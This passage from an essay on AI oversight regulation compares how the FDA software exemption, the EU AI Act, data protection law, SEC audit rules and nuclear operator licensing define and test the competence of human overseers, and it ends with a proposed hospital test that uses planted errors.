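In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, but since 2016 the law has exempted some software that advises health professionals. Among other conditions, the software must let the professional "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it to diagnose or treat a patient. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

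Under the FDA's guidance, software should meet this condition by describing in plain language how it reaches its recommendations, what data its developers used and how well it performed in testing. In the 2022 version of the guidance, which the agency revised in January 2026, the FDA reasoned that a professional who has to act within minutes may not have time for an independent review.

The exemption covers only recommendations to health professionals. Software that makes recommendations to patients or their carers remains a medical device, even if it explains the basis for them clearly. The FDA doesn't enforce its requirements for many low-risk products of this kind, however. The exemption therefore rests on an assumption that laypeople can't review the basis of medical advice well enough to make regulation unnecessary. The administrator isn't a health professional, so software that advised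 her directly on patients' doses would probably fall outside the exemption.

The test applies to the software, and the law presumes the reader is competent because of her profession. A family doctor counts as a professional when she reads a recommendation about a rare cancer, even if she can't judge the quality of the trials it cites. In the dermatology study where the model cited sources, doctors relied on it when they shouldn't have. This suggests that giving someone the basis for a recommendation doesn't guarantee that they will review it usefully.

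### Rules that define or test competence

None of these rules requires the people who oversee AI to pass an exam or catch a minimum share of errors. The law can be more exact in other fields. Since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American companies have had to disclose whether their audit committee includes a financial expert, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) lists what such a person must understand. But the definition is loose enough that someone can qualify by having supervised people who prepare accounts. Bodkin and colleagues point to nuclear power, where regulators license the operators themselves.

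| Rule | What it requires | Does it define competence? | Does anyone test the individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A design that lets overseers understand and override the system | It lists abilities but sets no level | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority | No | No |
| EU data protection guidelines | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision | No | No |
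| UK data protection law | Meaningful human involvement | No, though ministers may say what counts as meaningful | No |
| FDA exemption | Software whose basis a health professional can review | By profession | Only through ordinary professional licensing |
| SEC rule on audit committees | Disclosure of whether there is a financial expert | Yes, by knowledge and experience | No |
| US nuclear licensing | Licensed reactor operators | Yes | Yes, by examination |

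Nuclear examiners can test operators because engineers know how a reactor should behave and can simulate its failures. A hospital could run a similar test for one AI system and one kind of decision. It could give the administrator old protocols with planted errors, as it might to test an AI critic, and let her use whatever help she normally has. The EU rules don't require such a test, but it would give the hospital much better evidence of "necessary competence" than a certificate from the supplier's course.
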